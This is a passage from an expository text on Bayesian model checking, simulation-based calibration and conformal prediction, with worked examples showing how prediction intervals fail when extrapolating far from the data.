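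The outcomes 1, 0, 1 from the curve $x^2$ give a value of 2, which is less than one standard deviation from zero, so the check does not reveal a problem. If the analyst takes each measurement 100 times and the averages are again 1, 0 and 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.24, and the value of 2 is more than eight standard deviations from zero. The analyst could therefore have used the extra data that made the model overconfident at $x=10$ to detect that the model was wrong.

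The result of a check depends on which feature of the data it tests. The outcomes 9, −20, 11 average zero, and so does the fitted line at the three inputs, so a check of the average would find no problem. Critics object that these checks use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it. As a result, the checks can have low power, and their tail probabilities are not uniformly distributed when the model is right. The statistician Andrew Gelman's talk *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) replies that low power means the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. This is a good answer if the analyst also checks aspects that the fitting does not control.

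The tail probabilities are still hard to interpret because they are not uniform when the model is right. In one of Little's examples, seven measurements have a sample standard deviation of 1, although the experimenter believes the true standard deviation is at least 1.5. The fitted model produces a sample variance this low 6.5% of the time, which Little considers low but not exceptional. If the check's tail probabilities cluster around one half when the model is right, 6.5% is stronger evidence against the model than it would be if they were uniform.

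A posterior predictive check compares the model with data the analyst already has. If the true curve is straight between −1 and 1 but bends sharply at 2, a check using outcomes at −1, 0 and 1 cannot detect the bend.

### Checking the computation

Software usually has to approximate the posterior, so an uncertainty band can also be wrong because of a programming error or a poor approximation. Analysts can test the software by simulating data from a known parameter value and checking whether the software recovers it, but Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) warn in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* that testing a single value can mislead. In Harris and Breheny's example of one measurement with an $N(0,1)$ prior, the correctly computed 80% interval covered a true value of 2 only 43% of the time, so an analyst who tested correct software on that value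 would look for an error that does not exist.

*Simulation-based calibration* draws the true values from the prior instead:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Run the software on that dataset to get, for example, 99 posterior draws.
3. Count how many of the draws are below the value from step 1. This count is the rank of the true value.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

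If the software is correct, all 100 possible ranks, from 0 to 99, are equally likely, because for any given dataset the true value and the posterior draws come from the same distribution. The draws also need to be roughly independent, so analysts usually thin the output of samplers that produce correlated draws.

The shape of the histogram helps diagnose errors. If the software reports half the correct standard deviation for a Gaussian posterior, the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each come up 26% of the time, which gives a U shape. A posterior that is too wide gives a hump in the middle, and one centered too high gives too many low ranks. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) uses these shapes to compare ways of carrying uncertainty from one stage of a spatial analysis to the next.

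A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior will pass the original version of the test, because the true values also come from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this flaw in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters. They especially recommend the likelihood of the simulated data. In the example with one measurement, the true value has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time, but a higher likelihood than a draw from the correct posterior only 50% of the time. A program that ignored the data would therefore produce too many high ranks.

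If the ranks of a parameter are uniform, its credible intervals at every level have the right prior-averaged coverage. Software that fits a straight line with $N(0,1)$ priors would pass, because all the simulated datasets come from straight lines. Yet its intervals at $x=3$ almost always miss when the true curve is $x^2$. Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both say that the method cannot test whether the model fits the real world, and they recommend combining it with checks on real data.

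### Setting the width from past errors

These checks may reveal that a model is wrong, but they do not tell the analyst how wide its intervals should be. *Conformal prediction* sets the size of prediction sets from past errors, and it works with any model. The most common version is *split* conformal prediction, which Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, adapt to Bayesian models:

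1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Give each calibration point a score that measures how badly the model predicted it, such as the absolute difference between the outcome and the posterior predictive mean.
4. With $n$ calibration points and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, find the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when they are sorted from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up.
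5. For a new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus that score.

With 99 calibration points and a target of 95%, the position is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the 95th smallest error sets the width. Now consider the new point's score, which nobody has seen yet. If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is in one of the first 95 places with probability 95%, and then the interval contains the new outcome. (Ties can only raise this probability.)

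The argument does not require the model to be right, the noise to be Gaussian or the sample to be large. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set and so gets wide intervals. But with fewer than 19 calibration points, the required position is beyond the largest score, and the only interval with guaranteed 95% coverage is the whole real line.

The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. For continuous scores from independent data, the coverage from a particular set of 99 points follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one calibration set in 40 gives coverage below 90%.

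In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) use this distribution to interpret conformal methods in Bayesian terms. They treat the distribution of future losses as unknown and derive a posterior for the average loss. The usual conformal rule controls only the mean of that posterior, but they recommend looking at all of it. In the example with 99 points, an analyst who wants to be at least 95% sure that coverage is 95% or more should use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. This method applies Bayesian inference to the errors, so the analyst does not need to trust the prior of the model that made the predictions. It still assumes that the calibration errors are representative of future ones.

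### Losing and restoring the widening

When the scores are absolute errors, the interval has the same width at every input. Calibration therefore discards the model's estimate of how uncertainty varies between inputs, including any widening away from the data.

Dividing each error by the model's predictive standard deviation $s(x)$ makes the intervals widen away from the data again. The scores are then $|y - m(x)|/s(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the predictive mean. The interval for a new input is $m(x) \pm q\,s(x)$, where $q$ is the score chosen in step 4. Its width is proportional to the Bayesian model's $s(x)$, with the overall scale $q$ set by the observed errors.

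The table shows both versions applied to the straight line fitted to the outcomes 1, 0, 1 at the inputs −1, 0 and 1, when the true curve is $x^2$. The calibration inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and their outcomes have noise variance 1. A large calibration set then gives a threshold of about 2.07 for the absolute errors and 1.78 for the scaled errors.

| Input | True curve | Bayesian 95% interval | Conformal, absolute errors | Conformal, scaled errors |
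|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 ± 2.2 | 0.5 ± 2.1 | 0.5 ± 2.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.5 ± 4.0 | 0.5 ± 2.1 | 0.5 ± 3.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 ± 11.5 | 0.5 ± 2.1 | 0.5 ± 10.5 |

Between −1 and 1, both conformal methods cover 95% of new outcomes on average. At $x=3$ and $x=10$, neither method's interval contains the curve. The scaled intervals are slightly narrower than the Bayesian ones, even at $x=10$, because the fitted line happened to be close to the curve at the calibration points, which were near the origin.

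Jaber and colleagues scale the errors of Gaussian processes by the posterior standard deviation in the same way. To use all of a small dataset for both fitting and calibration, they refit the model with each observation left out in turn. In their experiments, the widths of the intervals correlated significantly with the size of the model's errors. The scaling therefore helped show where the model was less accurate, at least for test inputs like those in the data.

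### Using the Bayesian model to choose the set

*Full* conformal prediction also avoids splitting the data. In Deliu and Liseo's Bayesian version, the analyst takes each possible value $y$ of the new outcome in turn, adds it to the dataset, refits the model, and calculates the posterior predictive density of every outcome, including $y$, at its own input. With 99 observations and a target coverage of 95%, she keeps $y$ if its density is at least the fifth smallest of the 99 observed outcomes' densities. The prediction set consists of all the values she keeps.

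The correct value of $y$ is exchangeable with the other 99 outcomes, so its density is among the lowest five of the 100 with probability 5%. Coverage is therefore at least 95% for any prior. Refitting the model for every candidate would be slow, but the analyst can reuse one set of posterior draws by giving more weight to the draws under which the candidate is more likely.

The prior still affects the size of the set. Deliu and Liseo describe a theorem by Peter Hoff about a version of the method that leaves out each observation when calculating its density. Under certain conditions, no other method with at least the same coverage produces smaller sets on average over the prior. A bad prior therefore makes the intervals longer but doesn't reduce their coverage.

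Deliu and Liseo tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 20 counts of successes, each from 20 trials with a success probability of 0.7. With Jeffreys' prior, the conformal intervals offered no clear advantage over ordinary Bayesian ones, which is unsurprising because that prior is known for good coverage. With strong priors that conflicted with the data, the coverage of the ordinary 90% intervals fell below 90%, while the conformal intervals kept their coverage by becoming wider. The test had no input $x$, so the new count always came from the same distribution as the others.

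### An average over familiar inputs

In regression, conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is averaged over all the inputs a new case might have. A procedure can therefore meet a 95% target even if its intervals always miss the outcome at inputs far from the data. Suppose that 99% of inputs are close to the data and their intervals cover 96% of outcomes, while the intervals for the remote 1% cover none. Overall coverage is then $0.99 \times 0.96 = 95.04\%$.

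Having a few remote points in the calibration set does not solve the problem. With 99 calibration points, about one would be remote. The rule uses the 95th smallest score, so increasing the four largest scores by any amount would not change the interval.

One remedy is to calibrate separately within groups of similar inputs, which Deliu and Liseo call Mondrian conformal prediction. A 95% interval for remote inputs needs at least 19 remote calibration points, so if only 1% of inputs are remote, the analyst needs about 1,900 points in total. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the remote group, which might include inputs at both 3 and 10.

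No method can guarantee 95% coverage at every single input in a useful way without assumptions about the data, according to a result by Lei and Wasserman that Deliu and Liseo cite. The reason is similar to the one given for inputs outside the sampled region. Suppose a range is so narrow that it contains only one input in a million. A dataset of 100 observations has only about a one in 10,000 chance of including an input from that range, so the outcomes there could be higher by any amount and the analyst would almost always report the same intervals. To have 95% coverage in every such case, the intervals in this range would have to be infinitely long.

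This argument applies even to inputs surrounded by data if the function may jump. If the analyst assumes the function is smooth, nearby observations become informative and finite intervals are possible, as in the Gaussian process coverage theorems. Far from the data, smoothness alone is not enough, as the earlier example of two smooth curves showed.

Intervals built from scores based on a predictive distribution can come closer to the target coverage at each input, because they adjust to changes in the noise level or in the shape of the distribution. Deliu and Liseo see this as a promising use of Bayesian models. How close the coverage comes to the target depends on how well the model describes the outcomes at that input, and nobody has tested that fit in regions far from the data.

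### Reweighting for new inputs

Sometimes an analyst knows that the new inputs will come from a different distribution than the old ones. This happens by design in *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses a model to choose the next experiment in a search for, say, a better drug. The goal is to find candidates better than those in the data, so the search tends to move away from the data. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, illustrate this with eight observations in one corner of a square. A standard rule for choosing the next experiment picks a point far from all eight, where predictions are not guaranteed to be reliable.

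Conformal prediction can allow for such a shift by giving more weight to the calibration points that resemble the new inputs. The weights are proportional to the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where the two densities describe the new and the old inputs. After scaling, the weights of the calibration points and the new point add up to one. The method keeps a candidate outcome if the total weight of the points that fit the model no better than the candidate, including the candidate itself, is more than $\alpha$.

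Reweighting requires that only the inputs shift, while the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. The analyst must also know or estimate the densities of the old and new inputs, which is hard when the inputs have many dimensions. The old data must include enough points in the region where the new inputs fall.

If they do not, the new point takes up too much of the weight. The candidate always counts towards its own total, so once the new point's weight exceeds $\alpha$, the method keeps every possible outcome. With 99 calibration points whose ratios average 1 and a target of 95%, this happens when $r(x)$ is above 5.2.

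For example, suppose the old inputs follow an $N(0,1)$ distribution and the new ones follow $N(1,1)$. The ratio is then $e^{x-0.5}$, which exceeds 5.2 when $x$ is above 2.15. About one in eight new inputs is that large, and for those the prediction interval is the whole line. If the new inputs follow $N(3,1)$, the interval is the whole line for more than four in five of them. With 999 calibration points instead of 99, and again taking the average ratio to be 1, these shares fall to less than 0.1% for $N(1,1)$ and 57% for $N(3,1)$.

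More calibration points help only if some of them fall among the new inputs. If all the old inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the new one is 10, the old density at 10 is zero. The new point then has all the weight, and the interval is the whole line, which is valid but useless, no matter how many calibration points there are. The plain method would give the finite interval $0.5 \pm 2.1$ from the table, but its guarantee does not apply there.

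Stanton and colleagues use this limit to direct the search towards inputs where the new point's weight is small enough for the conformal prediction to be informative. They acknowledge that their method lacks the formal guarantee, because each experiment depends on the results of earlier ones. In many of their tests, coverage at the chosen points still improved considerably without slowing the search. This is partly because the method stays closer to the data, which mostly avoids the extrapolation problem instead of solving it.

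They also point out that a conformal set on its own does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so the analyst cannot tell from its width whether more data would help.

### The lack of comparable cases

Haußmann and colleagues note that most methods for quantifying uncertainty are calibrated only for data from the same distribution as the training data, and that methods differ in whether they report more uncertainty after the distribution shifts. In their curve-fitting test, conformal prediction did no better than the other methods outside the training range because the errors used to calibrate it all came from inside that range.

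To get test cases far from the fitted data, an analyst can fit the model to the inner part of the data and calibrate on the outer part. This is more informative than a random split because it tests a kind of extrapolation, but errors at one distance may not resemble errors at another. For example, when the line fitted to 1, 0, 1 is used to predict the curve $x^2$, the error is 2.2 predictive standard deviations at $x=2$, 4.1 at $x=3$ and 16.9 at $x=10$. Calibrating at $x=2$ would widen the intervals somewhat, but the interval at $x=10$ would still be far too short.

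Comparable cases could also come from other problems. Suppose an engineer has extrapolated 99 earlier curves to ten times the range of their data and later measured all of them at that distance. She can divide the size of each error by the model's predictive standard deviation for that curve, then multiply the 95th smallest ratio by the standard deviation for the hundredth curve to get the half-width of its interval. If the hundred problems are exchangeable, this interval has at least 95% coverage, even though she has not measured the hundredth curve outside its original range.

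Such collections are rare, and the coverage is now an average over problems. It does not apply to the hundredth curve in particular if the engineer knows something that sets it apart, such as a physical threshold that none of the others had. She then has to decide which earlier curves are similar enough to include. This is the same reference class problem that arises in predicting whether Karl will fail his statistics exam.
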